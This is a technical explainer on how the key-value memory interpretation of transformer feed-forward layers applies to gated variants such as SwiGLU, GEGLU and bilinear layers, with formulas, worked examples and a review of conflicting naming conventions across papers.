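# Key-value readings of gated and bilinear feed-forward layers

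## What does the key-value reading say, and what does a gate add?

The key-value reading is a way to interpret the feed-forward layers in a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It treats each of these layers as a memory with thousands of entries. Each entry has two vectors, a key and a value. The key responds to some pattern in the text so far, and the layer adds the value to the model's running state in proportion to that response. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour by how its parts work, developed the reading on an older layer design. Most current models use a gated design, which replaces each key with two vectors.

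A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between positions, while feed-forward layers work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream with a vector for each token in its vocabulary and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

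### The ungated layer as a sum over units

In the original transformer, a feed-forward layer multiplies its input $x$, a normalised copy of the residual stream, by one matrix to get a longer inner vector. It applies an activation function $f$ to each coordinate of that vector and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the original size. A hidden unit is one coordinate of the inner vector, together with the weights that lead into it and out of it. Many papers call it a neuron. A layer of this kind, with a single input matrix, is an ungated layer. Without bias terms, its output is a sum over hidden units:

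$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Here $k_i$ contains the weights into unit $i$, and $v_i$ contains the weights out of it. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) call $k_i$ the key, $v_i$ the value and the number $f(k_i \cdot x)$ the memory coefficient.

So far this is only algebra, and it would also hold for a layer with random weights. The empirical claim is a conjecture that, in a trained layer, each key captures a particular pattern in the input and its value represents the distribution of tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

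Geva and colleagues tested the conjecture on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with a 1,024-dimensional residual stream and 4,096 units per layer. They sampled 160 keys and retrieved the 25 training passages with the highest coefficients for each key. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 passages. They found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key. One key in the lowest layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the top layer responded to text about television shows.

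To test the values, the team multiplied each $v_i$ by the model's output embedding matrix, which turns it into a ranking of the vocabulary. They then checked whether the top-ranked token matched the one that followed the key's strongest training example. The tokens almost never matched in the lower ten layers, but from layer 11 upward the match rate rose to about 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing.

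The evidence is therefore broader for keys than for values. A 3.5% match rate is far above chance, but most values lack that direct link to a next token. The evidence for keys is also limited, because it comes from the inputs with the highest coefficients, and we can infer little from it about what a moderate coefficient means.

The words "key" and "value" come from attention, and the resemblance is older than the 2020 paper. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace it to an appendix in an early version of the original transformer paper, which described two feed-forward layers as attention over parameters. Replace $f$ with a softmax and the layer becomes an attention-style memory, with coefficients

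$$\frac{\exp(k_i \cdot x)}{\sum_j \exp(k_j \cdot x)}$$

In attention, the coefficients are all positive and sum to one, so a better match for one key lowers the coefficients of the others, and the output is always a weighted average of the values. In an ungated feed-forward layer, each coefficient does not depend on the other keys, and the output is a plain sum that can be long, short or zero. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input gave between 10% and 50% of a layer's units a non-zero coefficient. An attention layer also computes its keys and values from the current text, whereas those of a feed-forward layer are fixed weights.

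### Three activation functions

Three choices of $f$ matter here:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(t) = t\,\Phi(t), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, introduced GELU as a function that weights inputs by their magnitude, where ReLU gates them by their sign. SiLU, also known as Swish, appears in Elfwing and colleagues (2017), *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*.

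For large positive $t$, ReLU, SiLU and GELU are all close to $t$. For negative $t$, ReLU is zero, while SiLU falls to a minimum of about −0.278 at $t \approx -1.278$ and returns towards zero as $t$ decreases further. GELU does the same, with a minimum of about −0.170 near $t = -0.75$. Geva and colleagues describe the memory coefficient as non-negative, which is correct for the ReLU model they studied. In a GELU or SiLU layer, a key that points away from the input gives a small negative coefficient, so the layer subtracts a little of the value. The amount subtracted is never more than 0.278 times the value, so one could round it to zero and leave the reading unchanged.

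All three functions can also be written as $f(t) = t \cdot s(t)$, where $s$ rises from 0 to 1 as $t$ increases. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) uses this form in its proofs. For ReLU, $s$ is a step at zero; for SiLU, it is the logistic sigmoid $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. A hidden unit's coefficient is then $(k \cdot x)\, s(k \cdot x)$. The key sets how far the unit is open, through $s(k \cdot x)$, and also supplies the amount, $k \cdot x$, that $s$ scales.

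### The gated family

A gated layer uses different vectors for those two jobs. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, introduced the Gated Linear Unit (GLU) for a convolutional language model, which predicts each word from a fixed window of preceding words. The layer computes two linear projections of its input, passes one through a sigmoid, and multiplies the result by the other, coordinate by coordinate. They noted that ReLU is a simplified case in which the gate depends only on the sign of the input. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, used GLU in the transformer's feed-forward layer and tried other activation functions in place of the sigmoid.

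The whole family fits one formula. Give each hidden unit a gate row $g_i$, an input row $u_i$ and an output vector $v_i$. Then

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i \varphi(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)\; v_i$$

The number $\varphi(g_i \cdot x)$ is the gate value. Its product with $u_i \cdot x$ is the unit activation, which takes the place of the memory coefficient. Only $\varphi$ changes from one member of the family to the next:

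| Layer | $\varphi(t)$ | Range of the gate value |
|---|---|---|
| GLU | $\sigma(t)$ | between 0 and 1 |
| ReGLU | ReLU | 0 and above |
| GEGLU | GELU | −0.170 and above |
| SwiGLU | SiLU | −0.278 and above |
| Bilinear | $t$ | any number |

The word "gate" fits the original GLU best, because its sigmoid ranges from 0 (shut) to 1 (open). In SwiGLU the gate value keeps growing with $g \cdot x$ (the "open positive tail" of *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026), so the gate row helps set the activation's size as well as switching it on. Near zero, $\mathrm{SiLU}(t)$ is close to $t/2$ (Loshchilov et al., *nGPT*, 2024), so a SwiGLU unit with a small gate dot product behaves much like a bilinear unit scaled by half.

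Shazeer compared the variants in a 12-layer encoder-decoder trained to fill in missing stretches of text, with parameters and computation held equal. After 524,288 training steps, log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.677 for the ReLU layer, 1.679 for GELU, 1.663 for the original GLU, 1.648 for bilinear, 1.645 for ReGLU, 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GEGLU. The bilinear layer has no activation function but still achieved about two thirds of the improvement from ReLU to GEGLU, so most of the benefit in this experiment came from multiplying two projections.

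Dauphin and colleagues found a different ranking in the convolutional model, where perplexity was about 20 points lower with the sigmoid gate than with the bilinear layer. Perhaps a transformer needs the sigmoid less because its attention layers already supply a nonlinearity. There is no settled explanation of why gating helps. Shazeer credited "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still calls the theoretical reasons poorly understood.

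A gated layer needs three matrices where an ungated one needs two, so keeping the parameter count fixed requires cutting the number of hidden units by a third. With a residual stream of dimension $d$, the usual $4d$ units become about $8d/3$, as Ge (2026) explains in *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers*. In Shazeer's model, this meant 2,048 units per layer instead of 3,072. On the key-value reading, the memory has fewer but more complicated entries.

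### Which models use which form

According to *Prox* (2026), a paper on making feed-forward layers more efficient, gated layers have largely replaced ReLU and GELU layers. SwiGLU is the most common form, used in models such as Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral.

Google's Gemma models are the main models that use GEGLU. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) treats Gemma 3 as a GEGLU model. The architecture section of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) names no activation function, so we can't assume that the newest generation still uses GEGLU.

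At least one current architecture, Nvidia's Nemotron-3, does not use gating. It uses squared ReLU, $f(t) = \max(0,t)^2$, with a single input matrix. *Training nGPT* (2026) adopted that design for comparability, then tested SwiGLU against it and recommended SwiGLU, although SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower. However, since $\max(0,t)^2 = \max(0,t)\cdot t$, a squared-ReLU unit is a ReGLU unit whose gate row and input row are the same vector.

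Many of the largest open models are also mixtures of experts. They replace one wide feed-forward layer with many narrower ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists entries from a public leaderboard in June 2026, and the seven highest-placed open-weight entries in that list are all mixtures of experts. The formula for a gated unit applies unchanged inside a SwiGLU expert.

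### Clashing names

Papers and code give the same three sets of weights many different names, and some of the names collide. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated units, use gate, in and out, where most model code has gate, up and down. The letters and numbers are worse:

| Term here | Word names | $W, V, W_2$ | w1, w2, w3 | $W^{(1)}, W^{(2)}, W^{(3)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
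| gate row | gate | $W$ | w1 | $W^{(1)}$ |
| input row | up, in | $V$ | w3 | $W^{(2)}$ |
| output vector | down, out | $W_2$ | w2 | $W^{(3)}$ |

The letters are Shazeer's. The lower-case numbers come from Meta's original Llama code, and *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* (2026) also uses w2 for the output matrix. The numbers in the last column follow *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024), and *Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) also uses $W_2$ for the up projection. Without a formula, a reader cannot tell whether "W2" reads from the residual stream or writes to it.

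The most confusing symbol is V, which stands for the matrix of values in Geva and colleagues, the linear projection on the input side in Shazeer, and the gate in Dauphin and colleagues. $W_{\text{in}}$ also changes meaning, because in an ungated layer it is the only input matrix and holds the keys, while in a gated layer it refers only to the input rows.

TransformerLens, a widely used library for looking inside language models, has its own labels for the intermediate numbers. According to Gerstner and Schütze, `hook_pre` is the gate row's dot product with the input, `hook_pre_linear` is the input row's, and `hook_post` is the unit activation.

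### One unit on four inputs

A two-dimensional example shows what the extra vector does. If a SwiGLU unit has gate row $g = (1,0)$ and input row $u = (0,1)$, its gate depends only on the first coordinate of the input and its linear projection only on the second, so its activation is $\mathrm{SiLU}(x_1)\cdot x_2$.

| Input $x$ | $g \cdot x$ | Gate value | $u \cdot x$ | Unit activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
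| (2, 1) | 2 | 1.76 | 1 | 1.76 |
| (2, −1) | 2 | 1.76 | −1 | −1.76 |
| (−1, 2) | −1 | −0.27 | 2 | −0.54 |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | −0.27 | −2 | 0.54 |

An ungated SiLU unit with key $(1,0)$ would give 1.76 on both inputs that begin with 2 and −0.27 on the other two. The gated unit separates the inputs within each pair. On $(2,1)$ it adds 1.76 times its output vector to the residual stream, and on $(2,-1)$ it subtracts the same amount. The gate has the same value in both cases, so the input row alone determines the sign.

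Two of the inputs have a closed gate, meaning a gate dot product of zero or below. On one of them, $(-1,-2)$, neither row matches the input, but the unit still adds a positive amount of its output vector because the product of two negative numbers is positive. A positive activation can therefore come from two quite different kinds of input. ReGLU would give exactly zero on both closed-gate inputs, but SwiGLU does not. Its gate value cannot fall below −0.278, but the activation can still be large because the gate value is multiplied by $u \cdot x$. With the same closed gate and $u \cdot x = 10$, the activation would be −2.69, larger in size than the 1.76 from the open gate on $(2,1)$. Gerstner and Schütze therefore record each unit's strongest examples separately for all four sign combinations.

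The sign of a gated unit's activation is also partly a convention. If we negate both the unit's input row and its output vector, the two minus signs cancel and the layer computes the same function, but all of the unit's activations change sign. We therefore can't interpret a negative activation without knowing the direction of the output vector. The same change doesn't work for an ungated ReLU unit, because negating its key changes which inputs activate it.

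A gate replaces the single key with two vectors. The coefficient, which was previously positive, zero or at most 0.278 below zero, can now have either sign and any size. Extending the key-value reading to a gated layer therefore requires deciding whether the key is the gate row, the input row or some combination of the two, and what it means to subtract a memory's value.

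## Which part of a gated unit is the key?

In an ungated layer, the key is a weight vector that we can inspect, and its match with the input sets the coefficient on the value. A gated unit has two such vectors, the gate row and the input row, so researchers who extend the key-value reading to gated layers have had to choose what to call the key. Some use the word for the gate row and some for the input row. Others use it for the unit activation, which depends on both rows and isn't a weight vector.

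### The gate row as the key

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, treat attention and feed-forward layers as versions of one classical device. An associative memory stores pairs of keys and values in a single matrix, and a query $q$ retrieves a mixture of the values:

$$S = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top, \qquad Sq = \sum_i (k_i \cdot q)\, v_i$$

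Replacing the plain dot product with an exponential gives attention without its normalisation, and replacing it with $\mathrm{ReLU}(k_i \cdot q)$ gives an ungated feed-forward layer. For SwiGLU, Zhong and colleagues keep the key inside the activation function and multiply the result by a second projection, which strengthens or weakens the response to that key.

Zhong and colleagues call the second projection the gating term, which is easy to misread because the gate is usually the branch that goes through the activation function. For example, the *SwiGLU* definition in ONNX, a standard format for exchanging neural networks, applies Swish to the gate and labels the other input linear. In the usual naming, their key is therefore the gate row, and their gating term is the input row's dot product with the input.

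The argument for this choice is mainly continuity, since the key stays where it was in the ungated layer. A calculation also suggests that the activation function helps retrieval. With $N$ random key-value pairs and keys of dimension $d$, the noise-to-signal ratio when retrieving one value is about $N/d$ for a plain dot product and $N/2d$ for ReLU, because ReLU zeroes the contributions of keys that point away from the query. If the key is the vector that selects entries, this favors the vector inside the activation function. But the calculation is for ungated layers and leaves out the second projection.

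### The input row as the key

In *MemoryLLM*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) assign the words the other way round, treating the gate as a learned reweighting of the keys. They built a transformer whose feed-forward layers read only the embedding of the current token, and they describe retrieval in two steps. The input's dot product with each input row gives an importance score for that memory entry, and then the gate value amplifies or suppresses the score.

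*STEM* (Sadhukhan, Cao et al., 2026) takes a similar view. It says the input rows generate the address at which the layer looks up its values, and the gate adjusts that address to the context. The paper uses this to explain why its models improved when a table of token-specific vectors replaced the input-row projection, but got worse when the table replaced the gate projection. But it also calls the gate rows a "second set of keys", so even in this account the input row isn't the only candidate for the key.

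Sadhukhan and colleagues call the single input matrix of an ungated layer the up-projection, and its rows are the keys. In their gated layer, the rows of the up-projection are still the keys, but the activation function is now applied to the gate projection instead. The input-row reading therefore keeps the keys in the matrix with the same name, whereas the gate-row reading keeps them in the matrix whose product with the input goes through the activation function.

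*Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) divides the layer into gate and value streams, with the linear branch as the value, and ONNX also calls the linear input the value. The same projection is therefore called a key, a gate or a value depending on the paper, although in the key-value reading the value is the output vector.

### The product as the key

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, define the key of a unit as the number that multiplies its output vector:

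$$a_i(x) = \varphi(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

Liu and colleagues looked for units whose response differs between true and false answers. They gave each model a question with each candidate answer and recorded every unit's key at the final token. For a small minority of units, the correct answer tended to produce the highest key among the candidates, and for another minority the lowest. The best units identified the correct answer far more often than chance. On 1,000 questions with eight choices each, guessing gets 12.5% right on average, and they put the probability of guessing at least 35.1% correctly at about $6 \times 10^{-76}$. That is too small for luck to explain the result, even with several hundred thousand units to choose from.

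There is no reason to separate the two rows for this purpose. The output vector enters the residual stream in proportion to the product, so the product is the right number to compare across answers. But the comparison only works within a question. When the team pooled a unit's keys over many questions, the distributions for true and false answers overlapped heavily because each question had a different baseline.

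Model editing methods, which alter weights directly to change a stored fact such as the capital of a country, use "key" for something larger. *DOW-KE* (2026) defines the key and the value as the input and output of the output matrix, so the key is the vector $a(x)$ of all the unit activations at one token position, and the value is everything the layer writes there. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) likewise takes the entire intermediate activation as the key and edits only the output matrix. In a mixture of experts, *MoEEdit* (2026) gives each expert its own key of this kind, and the router's weights combine the values.

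The per-unit and whole-layer uses are compatible. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) describes each column of the output matrix as a value associated with a key direction in activation space. For unit $i$, that direction is the $i$-th coordinate axis, because the layer would return $v_i$ if unit $i$ had an activation of 1 and all the others had 0.

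A simple edit shows why this definition suits editors. Suppose the output matrix is $W$, a prompt about the fact produces the key $a$, and we want the layer to return a new vector $z$ for it. We look for a small change $\Delta$ by minimising $\lVert (W+\Delta)a - z \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$, which gives

$$\Delta = \frac{(z - Wa)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2 + \lambda}$$

On another prompt with key $a'$, the edit changes the output by $(z - Wa)$ times $(a \cdot a')/(\lVert a \rVert^2 + \lambda)$. The effect on that prompt depends on how similar the two activation vectors are, not on how the layer produced them. *MuEdit* (2026) can therefore cover gating in one sentence, stating that the gated transformation produces the key and the output matrix maps it to the value as before.

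If the key is the product of the gate and input activations, it no longer identifies what the layer responds to. Geva and colleagues used "key" for a weight vector and "memory coefficient" for the number it produces, but the editing papers that cite them use "key" for the number. This shift also occurs with ungated layers. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes keys as activations, although it writes the layer with a single input matrix, which it labels $W_K$. Calling the gate row or the input row the key is compatible with the fact that the product multiplies the output vector. The product reading is true by definition, but it leaves open which input patterns make the product large.

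### What the algebra settles

The remaining question is which of the two rows is the key, and algebra answers part of it. We can multiply the input row $u$ by any non-zero number and divide the output vector $v$ by the same number without changing the unit's output. The sign symmetry that *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) also uses is the case where that number is −1. The trained weights therefore determine the line the input row lies on, but its length and sign along that line mean nothing until we also look at the output vector.

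The gate row is different. ReLU, GELU and SiLU all satisfy

$$\varphi(-t) = \varphi(t) - t$$

so negating $g$ changes the activation by $-(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)$, and no change of sign elsewhere in the unit can undo this. With $g \cdot x = 2$, a SwiGLU gate value of 1.76 becomes −0.24. A gate row has a definite direction. In SwiGLU its length matters too, since the length determines how sharply the gate turns on.

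This makes it awkward to read an input row by itself. Suppose we collect the texts with the largest $u \cdot x$ and find that they are about ships. An equally good copy of the same model has $-u$ in that place, so the same procedure returns the texts with the smallest $u \cdot x$. The symmetry also affects the truthfulness result. Changing the signs turns a unit whose key is highest for the correct answer into one whose key is lowest for it. Liu and colleagues found both kinds in much the same layers, mostly the middle and final ones, as we would expect if the difference between them were a convention. The symmetry doesn't affect editing, because the sign of unit $i$'s activation changes in both $a$ and $a'$, so their dot product stays the same.

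Still, the symmetry doesn't refute the input-row reading, because classical associative memory has it too. In $S = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ we can negate any key along with its value and store the same matrix. And a gated layer is very close to such a memory:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \Big(\sum_i \varphi(g_i \cdot x)\, v_i u_i^\top\Big)\, x$$

The gates set how much of each pair $v_i u_i^\top$ goes into the matrix, and the input then queries that matrix linearly. This is probably the best way to state the input-row reading. It makes the input row a key in the oldest sense of the word, but we have to read that key together with its value.

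In a bilinear layer the activation is $(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)$. Swapping the rows $g$ and $u$ doesn't change it, so calling one of them the key is arbitrary. In SwiGLU, swapping the rows makes a large difference only on some inputs. When $g \cdot x = 3$ and $u \cdot x = 4$, the swap changes the activation from 11.43 to 11.78. When $g \cdot x = 3$ and $u \cdot x = -4$, it changes the activation from −11.43 to −0.22. The difference is large mainly when one row matches the input and the other points away from it. The usual evidence about keys is the texts with the highest activations, but those texts tend to match both rows, so they provide little evidence about which row is which.

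A key should strongly activate its own unit when used as the input, but both rows of a gated unit can fail to do this. In an ungated unit, using the key $k$ as the input gives a coefficient of $f(\lVert k \rVert^2)$, which is large. In a gated unit, using the gate row $g$ as the input gives an activation of $\varphi(\lVert g \rVert^2)(u \cdot g)$, which is zero when $g$ is orthogonal to the input row $u$. Using $u$ as the input also gives zero in that case, because the gate value is $\varphi(0) = 0$. Gerstner and Schütze examined 12 models and found that many units have roughly orthogonal rows. For those units, neither row retrieves the value on its own.

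### A key that depends on the input

We can keep a single key per unit if we let it vary with the input. In an ungated unit, the gradient of the coefficient is $f'(k \cdot x)\,k$. Whatever the input, the direction in which the coefficient changes fastest is the key or its opposite. For a gated unit with activation $a(x) = \varphi(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla a(x) = \varphi(g \cdot x)\,u + \varphi'(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)\,g$$

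This vector is a local key: it tells us which small change to the input would raise the activation most. It always lies in the plane of the two rows, but its direction within that plane depends on the input. The SwiGLU unit from the earlier example, with $g = (1,0)$ and $u = (0,1)$, has a different local key on each of the four inputs:

| Input $x$ | Unit activation | Part along $g$ | Part along $u$ |
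|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.76 | 1.09 | 1.76 |
| (2, −1) | −1.76 | −1.09 | 1.76 |
| (−1, 2) | −0.54 | 0.14 | −0.27 |
| (−1, −2) | 0.54 | −0.14 | −0.27 |

At $(2,-1)$, the part along the gate row is negative. The activation there is below zero, so closing the gate a little would raise the activation.

The formula also shows when each simpler reading is a good approximation. When the gate is about to open, at $g \cdot x = 0$, its value is zero and the first term vanishes, so the local key of a SwiGLU unit is $\tfrac{1}{2}(u \cdot x)\,g$, which lies entirely along the gate row. When the gate is wide open, with say $g \cdot x = 10$ and $u \cdot x = 1$, the local key is close to $10u + g$, which lies mostly along the input row if the two rows have similar lengths.

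A local key describes how the activation changes with the input, so we can't use it to divide the activation among the features in $x$. For an ungated ReLU unit, the gradient's dot product with the input equals the activation, but for a bilinear unit it is twice the activation, because both factors grow with the input. Adding up gradient times input over the features therefore overcounts a bilinear unit's activation.

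### Reading gate rows in trained models

How much does a gate row tell us in practice? Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which uses SwiGLU, and Gemma-2-2B-it, which uses GEGLU. Their method, ROTATE, starts by multiplying a weight vector $w$ by the model's output embedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Most rows mix several concepts, so the scores have no clear meaning. ROTATE searches for a nearby vector $v$ whose scores $z$ have high kurtosis, meaning that a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest have almost none. It obtains $v$ by reflecting $w$ across a learned hyperplane, and it chooses the hyperplane by minimising

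$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(z)\big) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

The first term rewards kurtosis, and the rest keeps $v$ close to the original row. The method then masks the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times per row. Each resulting vector is a "vocabulary channel".

The team sampled 100 units from each of two layers in each model and applied ROTATE to their gate rows. A language model described each channel from its top tokens and the texts that activated it most, then wrote 40 sentences that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel counted as faithful if the unit's peak activation was significantly higher on the sentences that fitted.

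Faithfulness was between 0.46 and 0.71, depending on the layer. The baselines used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features. Taking the features most aligned with each gate row gave scores of 0.33 to 0.49, and random descriptions gave 0.17 to 0.25. The search for channels seems essential, because simply reading off the top tokens of the gate row in batches gave a score of 0.10 on a smaller sample of Gemma units.

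So gate rows contain readable patterns, usually several per row, but this isn't evidence that the gate row rather than the input row is the key. Avrahamy and colleagues chose the gate row because its activation is mostly positive, which simplifies the analysis, and they say that ROTATE applies equally well to the input row. They report faithfulness scores only for gate rows, so we can't compare the two. Their ablation test has the same limit. Removing a channel from the gate row brought the activation close to zero on texts that matched the channel and left it almost unchanged on others. But they measured the activation after removal as a fraction of the activation before, so the factor $u \cdot x$ cancels.

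The team then used both rows to describe whole units. They treated the gate row as controlling whether a unit fires and the input row as setting the sign, so they wrote one description for positive activations and one for negative. In a pilot on 20 Llama units, they compared several ways of combining the channels, with a language model as judge. For positive activations, the version that used all gate channels but only the input-row channels of the matching sign won 78.3% of its comparisons, against 35.0% for the version that used every channel of both rows. For negative activations, the figures were 57.5% and 37.5%. Twenty units is a small sample, but the input row's sign carried information that the gate row lacked.

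Gemma unit 9005 in layer 18, for example, has a gate row with one channel for words like "negative" and another for "until". On program code with comparison operators, the gate opens and the input row's dot product is positive. The activation reaches 2.76, which promotes tokens such as "positive" and "negative". On a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817", the gate also opens, but the input row's dot product is negative and the activation is −4.53. The unit therefore subtracts its output vector, and this promotes "until", "wasn't" and "wait". We could have listed both patterns from the gate row alone, but we couldn't have matched them to their outputs.

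### A constant added to the linear branch

OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight mixture of experts, has a slightly different gated unit. The model code in Hugging Face's *gpt-oss-20b-int4-g64-AutoRound / modeling_gpt_oss.py* adds 1 to the linear branch before multiplying it by the gate value. The documentation in LLM Compressor's *gpt oss* gives the same formula, with bias terms on all projections, and so does EasyDeL, a separate implementation. With $b_g$ and $b_u$ for the biases, the activation is

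$$a(x) = \varphi(g \cdot x + b_g)\,(u \cdot x + b_u + 1), \qquad \varphi(t) = t\,\sigma(1.702\,t)$$

where $\varphi$ is a common approximation to GELU. The code also caps the gate's input at 7 and keeps $u \cdot x + b_u$ between −7 and 7, so the linear factor runs from −6 to 8.

Multiplying out the last bracket turns the unit into the sum of an ungated unit with activation $\varphi(g \cdot x + b_g)$ and an ordinary gated unit, both with the same output vector. This favours the gate-row reading, because when $u \cdot x + b_u = 0$ the unit behaves exactly like an ungated unit whose key is the gate row, and the input row only raises or lowers that unit's activation. The input-row reading is weaker, because an entry with an importance score of zero still contributes its value. The product reading is unaffected, and an editing method can use the new product as its key without any other change.

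However, the constant matters less than it seems to, because the linear branch already has a trainable bias. Apart from the limits on the branch's range, a layer without the added 1 could compute the same function with a bias larger by 1. The sign symmetry also survives if the limits don't come into play, since we can still negate the input row and the output vector if we replace $b_u$ with $-b_u - 2$. The constant does change the starting point. If training begins with small weights and biases, the linear factor is close to 1 and every unit starts out as a nearly ungated one with the gate row as its key. Training can change this, and a unit that learns a bias of −1 is an ordinary gated unit again.

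## What input pattern does a unit match when two projections are multiplied?

An ungated ReLU unit is active on the half of the input space where $k \cdot x > 0$. Its coefficient grows in proportion to the input's distance from the boundary $k \cdot x = 0$, a flat surface through the origin. A gated unit has two boundaries, $g \cdot x = 0$ and $u \cdot x = 0$, that divide the input space into four regions. The unit is strongly positive where both dot products are positive, and strongly negative where $g \cdot x$ is positive and $u \cdot x$ is negative. In the two regions where $g \cdot x$ is negative, the gate is closed and the unit is usually only weakly active.

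### The size of the four regions

Only the angle $\theta$ between the two rows matters for the size of each region. The region where both dot products are positive is a wedge with an opening angle of $\pi - \theta$, so it covers half the space if the rows are identical and a quarter if they are orthogonal. Suppose the input is an isotropic Gaussian vector, which is equally likely to point in any direction. The probability that it falls in the wedge is then the opening angle divided by a full turn. With $\rho = \cos\theta$, this is

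$$P(g \cdot x > 0,\ u \cdot x > 0) = \frac{\pi - \theta}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

| $g \cdot x$ | $u \cdot x$ | SwiGLU activation | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | strongly positive | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| positive | negative | strongly negative | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0 |
| negative | positive | weakly negative | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0 |
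| negative | negative | weakly positive | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The sign symmetry lets us negate the input row, which changes $\rho$ to $-\rho$ and swaps the strongly positive and strongly negative regions. Units with a negative cosine are therefore not a separate kind.

### The best-matching direction

Which input of a given length activates the unit most? When the gate is wide open, $\varphi(t)$ is close to $t$ and the activation is nearly the plain product of the two dot products. For an input of length $r$ in the plane of the two rows, at an angle $\alpha$ from the line midway between them, the product is

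$$(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x) = \lVert g \rVert \lVert u \rVert\, r^2\, \frac{\cos 2\alpha + \rho}{2}$$

For inputs of a given length, the product of the two projections is largest at $\alpha = 0$, where the input points halfway between the unit's two rows. A gated unit therefore matches this direction best, however long each row is. SiLU shifts the direction slightly towards the gate row, by at most 3.5 degrees when the rows are orthogonal. An input between two orthogonal rows retrieves the value, even though an input along just one of them does not.

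Multiplication also makes the match narrower. The activation of an ungated ReLU unit falls to half its maximum when the input turns 60 degrees away from the key. The activation of a gated unit with a wide-open gate falls to half after a turn within the plane of 45 degrees if the rows are identical, or 30 degrees if they are orthogonal.

### How far the unit resembles a logical AND

The unit resembles a logical AND of the gate condition and the input condition only where its activation is strongly positive. A unit that adds the two projections can be strongly positive even when one condition fails. If $g \cdot x = 10$ and $u \cdot x = -1$, an ungated ReLU unit whose key is $g + u$ has a coefficient of 9, while the gated unit has an activation of about −10.

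A gated unit differs from an AND when a condition fails. The AND returns "false", which has no effect, but the gated unit can subtract its output vector. Gerstner and Schütze illustrate this with a hypothetical unit whose gate row detects that the next word should be a verb and whose input row detects the prediction "review". When the gate row detects that a verb should come next, the activation is strongly positive if the residual stream points towards "review" and strongly negative if it points away.

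Describing the product as an AND also leaves out degree. When a SwiGLU unit's dot products go from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2, its activation rises from 1.76 to 7.86, although the same conditions hold. A large factor can also make up for a small one, so dot products of 10 and 0.18 give an activation of 1.80, about the same as 2 and 1. A text that strongly activates a unit may therefore match one row very well and the other hardly at all, and we can't tell from the activation alone whether both conditions were clearly met.

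### Why real inputs differ

The residual stream is not isotropic. It has a non-zero average, and it varies much more in some directions than in others. The second problem is easy to repair. If the input is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula still holds once we replace $\rho$ with the correlation between the two dot products:

$$\rho_\Sigma = \frac{g^\top \Sigma u}{\sqrt{(g^\top \Sigma g)(u^\top \Sigma u)}}$$

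Two orthogonal rows can have highly correlated dot products with the input when text that raises one dot product also tends to raise the other. The angle between the rows depends only on the weights, so we need data to know how often the dot products agree.

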